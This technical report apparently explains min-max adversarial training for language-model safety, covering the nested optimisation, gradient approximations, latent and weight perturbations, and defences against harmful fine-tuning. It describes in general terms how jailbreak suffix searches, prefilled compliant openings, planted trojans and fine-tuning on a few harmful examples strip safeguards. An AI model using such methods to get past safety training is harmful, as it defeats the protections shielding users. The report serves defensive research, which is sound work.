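# Min-max adversarial training for aligning language models, and how its gradients are approximated

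## The nested training problem and where it came from

Adversarial training prepares a machine-learning model for deliberate attack by nesting one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is to find a change, or perturbation, that makes the model behave as badly as possible. The outer problem is to adjust the model so that it behaves well despite that change. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers and have since applied it to language models, mainly to stop a model from helping with harmful requests that an attacker has disguised, or from losing its safeguards when someone trains it further. Solving the inner problem thoroughly at every step requires far more computation than ordinary training, so practical methods take only a few inner steps, and many also ignore how the inner solution shifts when the model changes. Much of the technical debate concerns how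 much these two shortcuts reduce the effectiveness of the training.

This report describes in general terms what attacks optimise, what resources they need and how well they work, but omits the prompts and data that would let a reader repeat them.

### Weights, losses and safety training

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights, usually written $\theta$. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers from a table with one row per token. A stack of layers then transforms these lists, and the intermediate results passed between layers are called hidden activations. To write an answer, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

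Training needs a number that measures how wrong the model is. For a prompt $x$ and a desired response $y$, this loss is usually the cross-entropy

$$L(\theta,x,y) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the $t$-th token of the response after the prompt and the earlier tokens. The loss is near zero when the model treats the response as almost certain, and it grows as that probability falls. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, and a gradient step moves every weight a little way downhill: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, with a small step size $\eta$. The same calculation also gives slopes with respect to the input. An attacker can follow those uphill.

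Safety training uses the same method unchanged. In the simplest version, developers pair harmful requests with refusals and lower the loss on the refusals. Preference training starts from two answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Both make harmful answers rarer under ordinary prompting, but *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that role-play and hypothetical framings can still draw out answers that the model would otherwise refuse. Both losses cover only the examples that the developers happened to collect, and neither includes an attacker.

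### The min-max objective

The formula that brings the attacker in comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The objective is easiest to read from the inside out. For an input $x$ with correct output $y$ from the data $\mathcal{D}$, the $\max$ selects the perturbation $\delta$ in the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ that makes the loss largest when added to $x$. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over the data, and the $\min$ selects the weights that make the average smallest. The allowed set is usually a ball, meaning all $\delta$ whose norm $\|\delta\|$ is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation radius. If the final value is close to zero, almost no perturbation in the set can fool the model on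 this data. The objective provides no guarantee for perturbations outside the set.

The worst $\delta$ depends on the weights, so every change of $\theta$ changes the attack as well. A linear classifier shows this in full, because its inner problem has an exact solution, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out. Suppose that the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the score is $w^\top x + b$, and the loss is $\log(1+\exp(-y(w^\top x+b)))$. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ does most damage by moving every pixel the full distance, in the direction that the sign of its weight dictates. The score then moves towards the wrong side by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the nested problem collapses into an ordinary minimisation of

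$$\log\big(1+\exp(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w^\top x+b))\big).$$

The sum $\|w\|_1$ grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays within $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this was why many tiny changes can add up to a large error. Their linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% on attacked images that people could still read.

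### From a curiosity to a training method

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that barely perceptible changes to an image could make a network misclassify it. They named the altered images adversarial examples. They also trained on such examples, drawn from a pool that they constantly refreshed, and brought a small digit classifier below 1.2% error, compared with about 1.3% using a standard regularisation technique. They searched for the examples with a constrained optimiser that was too slow to run inside a training loop at any scale.

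Goodfellow and colleagues replaced that search with a single gradient calculation, $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, which is exact for a linear classifier and approximate for a deep network. Training with equal weight on clean and attacked digits cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, so the benefit came from searching for a damaging direction rather than from exposure to distorted inputs alone.

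In 2017, Mądry and colleagues added the general formula and evidence that one could solve it well enough to be useful. They traced the idea to robust optimisation and the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote in the 1940s about minimising the maximum risk, and they acknowledged two papers from 2015 that had already trained networks on a version of it with one-step attacks. They called it a saddle point problem. A saddle point is a pair of weights and perturbation from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. For the inner problem, they used projected gradient descent (PGD) on the negative of the loss. This is the same as projected gradient ascent on the loss, which takes repeated uphill steps and returns to the allowed set after each one. Against the strongest attack they tried, their digit classifier kept more than 89% accuracy, and their classifier for CIFAR10, a set of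 small colour photographs, kept about 46%. When they trained networks with too little capacity against a strong attack, the networks ended up giving every image the same label, a failure that has a close counterpart in language models.

### Why language was harder

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one slightly the way it can change a pixel's brightness. Following the gradient with respect to the input therefore leads to points that don't correspond to any token, and the attacker has to search through combinations of tokens instead. With a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal{V}|$, there are $|\mathcal{V}|^m$ possible suffixes of $m$ tokens.

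In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) compared the computation used by image and text attacks. Strong adversarial training for images used fewer than ten gradient steps per attack. The leading text attack of the time, which combined gradients with random search to find a suffix, could use up to 513,000 model evaluations. That was too much computation to repeat inside training, so they mixed human-written attack prompts into the training data instead. The optimised attack still succeeded 95% of the time, down from 96%. This is weak evidence against adversarial training itself, because the model never trained on the optimised attacks. It does show how far the defence had moved from the min-max objective to avoid the computation required by the inner problem.

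In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) got around this obstacle by perturbing word embeddings instead of the words themselves, since embeddings can be changed by small amounts and have gradients. They first had to normalise the embeddings, because otherwise the model could have learned embeddings so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. They proposed the technique only to improve classification and said it was not meant as a defence, because a perturbed embedding corresponds to no word and an adversary presumably has no access to the embedding layer.

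### What alignment added to the aim

An image classifier has a correct label to hold on to. For a harmful request there is no single correct answer, since the model may refuse in many ways or offer a safe alternative. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, state the aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathcal{A}(x)} C_\theta(x,x')\Big],$$

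where $x$ is a harmful request, $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of disguised versions that an attacker could construct, and $C_\theta(x,x')$ is the probability that the model's answer to the disguised version $x'$ complies with the original request. The objective thus minimises the probability of compliance under the worst disguise. Developers seldom optimise it directly. They usually pick a stock refusal and lower the cross-entropy loss on it, token by token, for each attacked prompt.

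Substituting a stock refusal trains the model at the points along that refusal, but gives it little training in how to continue an answer that has already begun to comply. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two models can have the same training loss even if one always returns to a refusal after a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities at different points in an answer can vary independently, which is not true of a real network with shared weights. Their experiments still showed the same weakness, as a model trained on fixed refusals refused far less often once they had forced the first few tokens of a compliant answer.

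The opposite failure is a model that refuses everything, like the image classifier with only one label. Jain and colleagues found that training on harmful prompts alone quickly made the model refuse harmless prompts too, so language-model versions of the objective usually include an extra term that rewards ordinary helpfulness. The choice of harmless data also matters. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, the model learned to refuse anything that looked like a jailbreak (a prompt built to get past safeguards), and the remedy was to alternate the attacks with harmless prompts in the same style.

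### Where the perturbation acts

In the embedding version, the model receives $E(x)+\delta$, where $E(x)$ is the sequence of token embeddings. Chat users can type only tokens, so the perturbation $\delta$ is a stand-in for the real threat, a user who disguises a harmful request. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) bases its method on the hypothesis that robustness in this continuous space carries over to real prompts. The radius $\epsilon$ is less meaningful here than for images, where it keeps the attack unnoticeable. Jain and colleagues observe that nobody checks a language model's input by eye, and they would rather limit the attacker's computing budget. In embedding space, $\epsilon$ is better understood as a setting that developers tune; Xhonneux and colleagues chose values between 0.05 and 0.1 relative to the average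 size of an embedding.

The perturbation can also enter deeper in the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model at a hidden layer into a first part $f_{\theta_1}$ and a second part $g_{\theta_2}$, and replaced the inner loss with

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x)+\delta),\,y\big).$$

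Casper and colleagues perturb activations to guard against failures that developers have not foreseen, rather than against an attacker who can reach the activations. These failures include new styles of jailbreak and trojans, which are hidden triggers that someone planted in the training data. Such failures may be hard to provoke by searching over inputs and easier to provoke by perturbing the activations, where the model represents concepts more compactly. Some perturbed activations correspond to no possible input. Casper and colleagues consider this an advantage because it may cover failures that an input search would miss, but it also means that part of the training effort goes into states that the model can never reach.

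When the perturbation acts on the weights, the loss becomes $L(\theta+\delta,x,y)$, and the threat is much more literal because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes refusal training as breaking down after a handful of such training steps. *Antibody* (2026) addresses a related risk for companies that keep their weights private but let customers fine-tune, which is that a customer's dataset may contain harmful samples. As few as ten harmful prompt-response pairs can be enough, according to earlier work cited in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). Training a model further on harmful data is called harmful fine-tuning.

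### When attacker and defender have different losses

In the min-max objective, the attacker raises the same quantity that the defender lowers. Real attackers often have a more specific goal, such as getting a chat model to give a particular harmful answer $\hat{y}$. The inner problem in Xhonneux and colleagues therefore minimises the loss on $\hat{y}$, while the outer problem raises that loss and also lowers the loss on a safe answer $y$. Because of the term for $y$, the inner and outer losses are not exact opposites. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) separates the two sides in a similar way. Its inner search looks for the point in an answer from which the model most favours a harmful continuation, and its outer step trains the model to resume refusing from there.

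The general form is a bi-level problem:

$$\min_{\theta} L_{\text{def}}\big(\theta,\delta^*(\theta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*(\theta)\in\arg\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L_{\text{att}}(\theta,\delta).$$

The attacker chooses the perturbation $\delta^*(\theta)$ that minimises its loss $L_{\text{att}}$, and the defender chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise $L_{\text{def}}$, taking that response into account. Setting $L_{\text{att}}=-L_{\text{def}}$ recovers the min-max objective.

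Harmful fine-tuning fits this form. The attacker starts at the released weights $\theta$ and takes gradient steps that lower the cross-entropy loss on harmful answers, reaching new weights $A(\theta)$. The perturbation is the displacement $A(\theta)-\theta$, and the length of the training run usually limits it. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 steps as an example and exclude attackers who could train a comparable model from scratch. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, the defender wants to keep the released model useful while minimizing the attack success rate at $A(\theta)$, which is the share of harmful requests that the attacked model fulfils. That rate has no usable gradient, so the defender instead lowers the cross-entropy loss on safe answers at $A(\theta)$.

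Making the attacker's and defender's losses exact opposites can cause problems on both sides. A worst-case change to the weights might turn every answer into gibberish, which raises the loss on refusals but doesn't help the attacker, so a defender who trains against it may spend effort preventing a harmless outcome. The defender's objective can also fail to give lasting protection. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to raise the attacker's cross-entropy loss, that loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then quickly fell. A different loss for the defender, which rewarded uncertainty in the attacked model's predictions, eventually held the attacker back throughout the attack.

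## Which gradient the outer step needs

After the inner search finds a harmful perturbation, the defender usually applies it to the model, holds it fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights using the resulting loss. This step ignores how the attacker's choice of perturbation depends on the weights. How much this matters depends mainly on how close the inner search came to the most harmful perturbation and on whether the attacker and defender use the same loss.

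### Who moves first

Suppose that a model has a single weight $w$, that the attacker controls a single number $d$, and that both can take any value from $-1$ to $1$. The loss is $(w-d)^2$, so the defender wants $w$ to be close to $d$ and the attacker wants the opposite. If the defender moves first, the attacker answers with whichever end of the interval is farther away, and the loss is $(1+|w|)^2$. The defender's best choice is $w=0$, which limits the loss to 1. If the attacker moves first, the defender copies $d$ and the loss is 0:

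$$\min_w\max_d\,(w-d)^2 = 1,\qquad \max_d\min_w\,(w-d)^2 = 0.$$

A saddle point would be a pair $(w^*,d^*)$ for which

$$L(w^*,d)\;\le\; L(w^*,d^*)\;\le\; L(w,d^*)\quad\text{for all } w \text{ and } d,$$

and no such pair exists here. If $w^*$ equals $d^*$, the attacker gains by moving away, and if they differ, the defender gains by moving to $d^*$. The order of play would make no difference if the loss were convex in the weights (bowl-shaped) and concave in the perturbation (dome-shaped), since the two values are then equal by the classical minimax theorem. The loss $(w-d)^2$ is bowl-shaped in both. The loss of a deep network is in general neither convex in the weights nor concave in the perturbation.

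Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, treat adversarial training as a leader-follower game, in which one side commits first and the other answers. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The defender picks a model, and the attacker then picks a perturbation with that model in view. A leader-follower solution is a pair $(\theta^*,\delta^*)$ for which

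$$L(\theta^*,\delta)\;\le\; L(\theta^*,\delta^*)\;\le\; \max_{\delta'\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,\delta')\quad\text{for all } \theta \text{ and } \delta.$$

The only difference from a saddle point is on the right-hand side, where the attacker can respond again whenever the defender considers other weights. A solution of this kind always exists if the loss is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets. In the example, the solutions are $w=0$ with $d=1$ or $d=-1$. A saddle point may not exist even for a smooth function such as $\sin(x+y)$. The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues minimises the defender's worst-case loss, which makes sense whether or not there is a saddle point.

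Finding the leader-follower solution exactly is NP-hard in general, and gradient training only explores the neighbourhood of its current weights. Jin and colleagues therefore define a local version. A pair $(\theta^*,\delta^*)$ is a local minimax point if there are a number $r_0>0$ and a function $h$, with $h(r)\to 0$ as $r\to 0$, such that for every $r\le r_0$ and all $\theta$ and $\delta$ within distance $r$ of the pair,

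$$L(\theta^*,\delta)\;\le\; L(\theta^*,\delta^*)\;\le\; \max_{\|\delta'-\delta^*\|\le h(r)} L(\theta,\delta').$$

The defender may make a small change, and the attacker may respond within a small neighbourhood of its current position. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) describes the defender at a point defined this way as doing robust optimisation over an infinitesimally small set.

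Every local saddle point is a local minimax point, but the reverse does not hold. Jin and colleagues give the example $-x^2+5xy-y^2$ at the origin, where the defender controls $x$ and the attacker controls $y$. With $y$ held at zero, the loss is $-x^2$, so the origin appears to be a maximum that the defender should leave in either direction. But the attacker's best response to any $x$ is $y=5x/2$, which makes the loss $5.25x^2$, and the origin is then a minimum. Ignoring the attacker's response therefore gives the wrong curvature, although the slope at the origin is zero either way.

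Adversarial training of a deep network thus aims at the leader-follower solution, but a local minimax point is usually the most one can hope to reach with gradient steps, and even that may not exist. The loss $(w-d)^2$, for example, has none. At $w=0$ and $d=1$, the defender could lower the loss by raising $w$ if the attacker were limited to values near 1. The attacker's option of jumping to $d=-1$ keeps $w$ at zero. An inner search that always started from its previous answer could miss that jump. Mądry and colleagues start from a new random perturbation each time an example comes up.

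The theory also supports having the attacker move faster than the defender. In gradient descent-ascent, the defender takes one small step to lower the loss for every $\gamma$ small steps the attacker takes to raise it. Jin and colleagues prove that, as $\gamma$ grows without limit, the points where this process can settle stably are the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. For any fixed $\gamma$, there are losses on which it settles somewhere else. The proof assumes a twice-differentiable loss and vanishingly small steps, so it doesn't establish how many inner steps a language model needs.

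### The slope of a worst case

Write $\phi(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,\delta)$ for the worst-case loss on one example. The outer step needs the gradient of $\phi$, and the maximum in the definition makes it unclear whether one can simply hold the perturbation fixed. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives conditions under which one can. In the version that Mądry and colleagues use, the allowed set $\mathcal S$ must be non-empty and compact (for ordinary vectors, closed and bounded), $L(\theta,\delta)$ must be differentiable in $\theta$ for every $\delta$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta)$ must vary continuously with both. Then $\phi$ has a slope in every direction $v$,

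$$\phi'(\theta;v)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S^*(\theta)} v^\top\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta),$$

where $\mathcal S^*(\theta)$ is the set of perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one such perturbation $\delta^*$, then $\phi$ is differentiable and

$$\nabla\phi(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta^*).$$

The defender can therefore find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and take an ordinary gradient in the weights. The theorem does not require the loss to be convex in the weights or concave in the perturbation, which is why people apply it to neural networks.

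Many neural networks break the conditions of Danskin's theorem because they contain the ReLU function $\max(0,z)$, which has a kink at zero, so the gradient is not continuous. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks form a set of measure zero and that training will in practice never land on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general theorem for losses with kinks, under a regularity condition, in which a set of generalised gradients replaces the single gradient.

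The more serious problem is that the inner search finds only an approximate maximiser. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem then does not strictly apply, but that adversarial training still gives good robustness in practice against the type of perturbation used in training.

Liang and colleagues construct a case where the approximation fails completely. Their worst-case loss is

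$$\phi(\theta)=\max_{-1\le x\le 1}\,\max(\theta x,0)^2,$$

which corresponds to a one-layer ReLU network with squared loss and a single data point. At $\theta=1$ the worst input is $x=1$, and the slope of $\phi$ is 2. The point $x=0$ also satisfies the first-order condition for a maximum, because the gradient with respect to $x$ is zero there. An inner search that starts at $x=0$ never leaves it, the outer gradient at $x=0$ is zero as well, and training stops as if the model were already robust.

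Mądry and colleagues defend the use of local maxima by shrinking the allowed set to a region in which the local maximum is the global one. The theorem then holds, but only for a weaker attacker who has to stay in that region, and the region may change at the next step. Their experiments are better evidence, because the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training on both datasets.

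Jin and colleagues prove a guarantee that allows for an inexact inner search. Suppose that the search always comes within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum loss and that the defender takes ordinary gradient steps with the perturbation frozen. For weights picked at random from those visited in $T$ steps, the expected squared gradient norm of a smoothed version of $\phi$ is at most a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, plus $4\ell\varepsilon$, where $\ell$ bounds how fast the gradient of the loss can change. The search therefore has to come close to the maximum loss, but not necessarily to the worst perturbation. The result requires a smooth loss, and one usually cannot verify how small $\varepsilon$ is for a large network.

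### The interaction term

Let $\hat\delta(\theta)$ be the perturbation that the inner search actually returns at weights $\theta$. The loss that the defender experiences is $F(\theta)=L(\theta,\hat\delta(\theta))$, and by the chain rule its gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla F(\theta)=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\hat\delta)}_{\text{direct part}}+\underbrace{\Big(\frac{\partial\hat\delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta L(\theta,\hat\delta)}_{\text{interaction term}}.$$

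The direct part is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights $\theta$, with the perturbation held fixed. The interaction term multiplies the Jacobian $\partial\hat\delta/\partial\theta$, which describes how the perturbation changes with the weights, by the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation. Using only the direct part is called the first-order approximation because it drops the Jacobian, which contains second derivatives of the loss when the perturbation comes from a gradient-based search.

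At an exact maximum in the interior of the allowed set, $\nabla_\delta L$ is zero, so the interaction term is also zero whatever the Jacobian is. A small change in the weights would change the attacker's perturbation, but the change in perturbation has no first-order effect on the loss.

The worst perturbation often lies on the boundary of the allowed set instead, where $\nabla_\delta L$ need not be zero. For a Euclidean ball of radius $\epsilon$, this gradient points straight outwards, $\nabla_\delta L=\lambda\delta^*$ with $\lambda\ge 0$, since otherwise the attacker could raise the loss without leaving the ball. When the weights change slightly, the worst perturbation stays on the surface, and differentiating $\|\delta^*\|^2=\epsilon^2$ gives $(\partial\delta^*/\partial\theta)^\top\delta^*=0$. The perturbation therefore moves at right angles to the gradient, and the interaction term is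 again zero. If each coordinate has its own limit, the worst perturbation often sits in a corner, and a small change in the weights doesn't move it, so the term is zero there too. These arguments assume that the allowed set does not depend on the weights. If the radius is a fraction of the average embedding size and training also changes the embeddings, the boundary moves and the interaction term can be nonzero.

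A small example shows what happens when the search stops early. Take

$$L(w,d)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2+wd-d^2$$

at $w=1$. The slope in $d$ is $w-2d$, so the worst perturbation is $d^*=w/2=0.5$. Substituting it gives $\phi(w)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2+\tfrac14w^2$, whose slope at $w=1$ is 0.5. The direct part, $(w-1)+d$, is also 0.5 at $d^*$, as it should be under Danskin's theorem.

If the attacker takes only one step of size 0.25 from $d=0$, where the slope is $w$, the search returns $\hat d=0.25w=0.25$. The direct part of the gradient is therefore 0.25, half of the correct value. The perturbation moves by 0.25 for each unit of $w$, and the loss still has a slope of $1-2(0.25)=0.5$ in $d$, so the interaction term is $0.25\times0.5=0.125$. Differentiating through the inner step adds this term and gives 0.375, which is closer to the correct 0.5 but still too small.

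With more inner steps of the same size, both gradients approach the correct value. After $n$ steps, the first-order gradient is $0.5(1-2^{-n})$, and the gradient from differentiating through the steps is $0.5(1-4^{-n})$. In this example, differentiating through $n$ steps is as accurate as taking $2n$ steps and treating the result as a constant. The advantage of differentiating depends on the loss being a simple dome in $d$ and the step not overshooting.

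A step of size 1 would overshoot the maximum and land at $d=w$, where the loss is the same as with no perturbation. At $w=1$, the differentiated gradient would then be 0 and the first-order gradient would be 1. Neither is the gradient of the worst-case loss. The value of 0 is the exact slope of the loss against this ineffective attacker. More generally, differentiating through the inner steps gives the correct gradient for the attacker in the training loop, which may be much weaker than the worst case.

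For some common attacks, the interaction term is zero even when the perturbation is poor. Mądry and colleagues moved every pixel by a fixed amount per step, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. A small change in the weights almost never changes a sign, so the perturbation stays the same and its Jacobian with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere. Differentiating through these steps therefore gives the same outer gradient as treating the perturbation as constant, and only a better search for the perturbation can improve that gradient.

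### When several perturbations tie

If several perturbations attain the maximum, $\phi$ has no single gradient. Mądry and colleagues claimed that a small enough step against the gradient at any one of them still lowers the worst-case loss. They argued from the fact that the slope of $\phi$ along that gradient is positive. If $\phi$ were smooth, the slope in the opposite direction would then be negative, but at a tie $\phi$ can have a kink and rise in both directions.

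In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues pointed out the mistake and gave a counterexample in which the step raises the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. The same thing can happen with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and two possible perturbations. Suppose the loss is $2a+b$ under the first perturbation and $-a+b$ under the second. At $a=b=0$ the losses tie, and their gradients are $(2,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. A step of size $\eta$ against $(2,1)$ lowers the first loss to $-5\eta$ but raises the second to $\eta$, so the worst-case loss rises. A step against $(-1,1)$ raises the first loss to $\eta$ instead. However, a step against $(0,1)$, which is one third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second, lowers both losses by $\eta$.

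The remedy follows from Danskin's formula, in which the slope of the worst-case loss in a given direction is the largest slope over all the maximisers. Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), collects several strong perturbations and combines their gradients into a direction that lowers the loss under all of them. DDi improved robustness faster early in training for smooth networks without batch normalisation, which rescales activations. Ordinary training still did better for ReLU networks with batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory cannot explain why.

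Later experiments on text give less reason to adopt the remedy. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, applied DDi to classifiers of film reviews and other short texts. Against TextFooler, an attack that substitutes words, accuracy on film reviews appeared to rise from 17.8% with ordinary training to 56.5%. But the models had become almost completely certain of every prediction, which left the attack with hardly any signal to follow. When the attacker rescaled the model's outputs to a normal level of confidence, used the rescaled outputs to find adversarial examples, and tried those examples on the original model, accuracy fell to 18.4%. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step in DDi that normalises the gradient. Adding that step to ordinary training, with no attacker, gave an apparent accuracy of 47.2%, which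 fell to 18.8% when the attack used rescaled outputs in the same way.

The mathematical objection is valid, but it is unclear how often it matters. Exact ties between maxima are probably rare, though near-ties seem to be common in image networks. Mądry and colleagues searched from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found local maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses. With a near-tie, a descent step using the ordinary gradient does reduce the worst-case loss, but the step may have to be very short.

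Training can also recover from a step that raises the worst-case loss. In the two-weight example, the second perturbation is the worst one after the first bad step, so the next step goes against its gradient, $(-1,1)$. The weights are then $(-\eta,-2\eta)$, the two losses are $-4\eta$ and $-\eta$, and the worst case is lower than at the start. Jin and colleagues prove a guarantee that similarly allows for bad steps. It covers ties and uses the gradient at one near-maximiser per step, but it limits the average slope over the run and doesn't ensure an improvement at every step.

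### When attacker and defender should want different things

Everything so far has assumed that the attacker and defender use the same loss, usually cross-entropy. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is a mistake even for image classifiers, where the two sides have exactly opposite goals. Both goals concern the classification error, which is either 0 or 1 and has no useful gradient. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on this error, so the defender limits the error by minimising it. But maximising the bound doesn't guarantee the attacker an error, since the bound can rise while the predicted label stays correct.

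They illustrate this with two possible outputs of a ten-class classifier. One perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and every other class 0.10. The classifier is still right, and its cross-entropy loss is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a rival 0.51, so the classifier is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy prefers the first perturbation and misses a successful attack. The gap between the two losses widens as the number of classes grows.

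For the attacker, Robey and colleagues replace cross-entropy with the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one,

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\;\max_{j\ne y}\;\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big],$$

where $f_\theta(\cdot)_j$ is the score that the network gives to class $j$ before the scores become probabilities. If the maximum is positive, the perturbation causes an error, and if it isn't, no perturbation in the set does. The defender keeps cross-entropy. Their attack, called BETA (best targeted attack), searches separately for each wrong class and keeps the most successful result.

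The experiment compared ordinary adversarial training with BETA training on a mid-sized network and CIFAR10, using ten inner steps for each. The test attacks changed each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels. The figures below are accuracies under attack for the best and last checkpoints of each run. APGD is a version of projected gradient ascent with an adaptive step size.

| Training method | 40-step attack, best | 40-step attack, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
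|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| BETA | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |

At the best checkpoint the methods are about equal. With BETA, accuracy under attack hardly falls as training continues, whereas with ordinary adversarial training it peaks early and then declines on test images, a problem called robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues attribute this difference to the correct choice of losses. The comparison doesn't establish that, because BETA also does far more searching per image, with a separate search for each of nine wrong classes. BETA is clearly effective as an attack. On nine leading robust models, accuracy under BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks that ran for more than three times as many iterations and with several restarts.

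With only two classes, cross-entropy always rises with the margin, so the two losses have the same maximiser and the objection does not apply. A language model chooses among thousands of tokens at each position, so the objection could matter more, and searching separately for every wrong token is impractical. The embedding attack used by Xhonneux and colleagues avoids the problem differently. It lowers the cross-entropy on a chosen harmful answer, which minimises an upper bound on the attacker's failure.

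Different losses have a consequence for the outer gradient that is easy to overlook. The interaction term becomes

$$\Big(\frac{\partial\delta^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta L_{\text{def}}(\theta,\delta^*),$$

and at the attacker's optimum it is the gradient of the attacker's loss that vanishes. The gradient of the defender's loss generally does not, so Danskin's theorem no longer helps. Suppose that the attacker maximises $wd-d^2$ as before, while the defender minimises $\tfrac12(w-1)^2+d$. The attacker again picks $d^*=w/2$. At $w=1$ the direct part is zero, and the whole of the correct gradient, 0.5, comes from the interaction term. A defender who used the first-order approximation would stay at $w=1$ indefinitely, even against a perfect attacker. The BETA training algorithm uses this same approximation, since it inserts the perturbation and differentiates the defender's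 loss at that point. Its results suggest that the missing term did little harm on CIFAR10, where the two losses are closely related.

### Two separate choices

A defender has to choose how many inner steps to take and, separately, whether to differentiate through them. The two choices are easy to confuse because methods that save compute often take few steps and also skip the differentiation. But a single-step method can still account for how its step depends on the weights, and a first-order method, which ignores that dependence, can still run a long and careful search. The gradients in the table are for the example in which the correct value is 0.5.

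| | Perturbation treated as a constant | Differentiation through the inner steps |
|---|---|---|
| **One inner step** | Cheapest option, used by Goodfellow and colleagues; gradient 0.25 | Includes the attacker's response over one step; gradient 0.375 |
| **Several inner steps** | Standard adversarial training, used by Mądry and colleagues; gradient 0.469 after four steps | Unrolled meta-gradient; gradient 0.498 after four steps |

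The lower right-hand cell is the approach of MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which finds weights that adapt well to a new task after a few gradient steps. With this approach, the defender computes the outer gradient by multiplying the Jacobians of all the inner steps.

Taking more inner steps can partly substitute for differentiating through the search, and vice versa, when both sides use the same loss and the search is approaching the true maximum. Neither helps in the ReLU example from Liang and colleagues, because a search that starts at $x=0$ stays there for every nearby value of the weight. It moves only if it starts somewhere else. When the losses differ, a longer search does not remove the interaction term. This matters most for harmful fine-tuning, where the attacker lowers the loss on harmful answers and the defender cares about the loss on safe ones. A longer simulated attack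 may be more realistic, but it does not necessarily make the first-order gradient more accurate.

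## Solving the inner problem with gradient steps

Most defenders search for a harmful perturbation by following the gradient of the loss uphill. A single step takes the least compute, and it is enough if the slope of the loss is nearly constant throughout the allowed set. But training against one-step attacks can destroy this property. When that happens, the model resists one-step attacks, but longer searches defeat it almost every time.

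### One step from a linear approximation

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, taken at $\delta=0$. For small perturbations,

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,x,y)+g^\top\delta.$$

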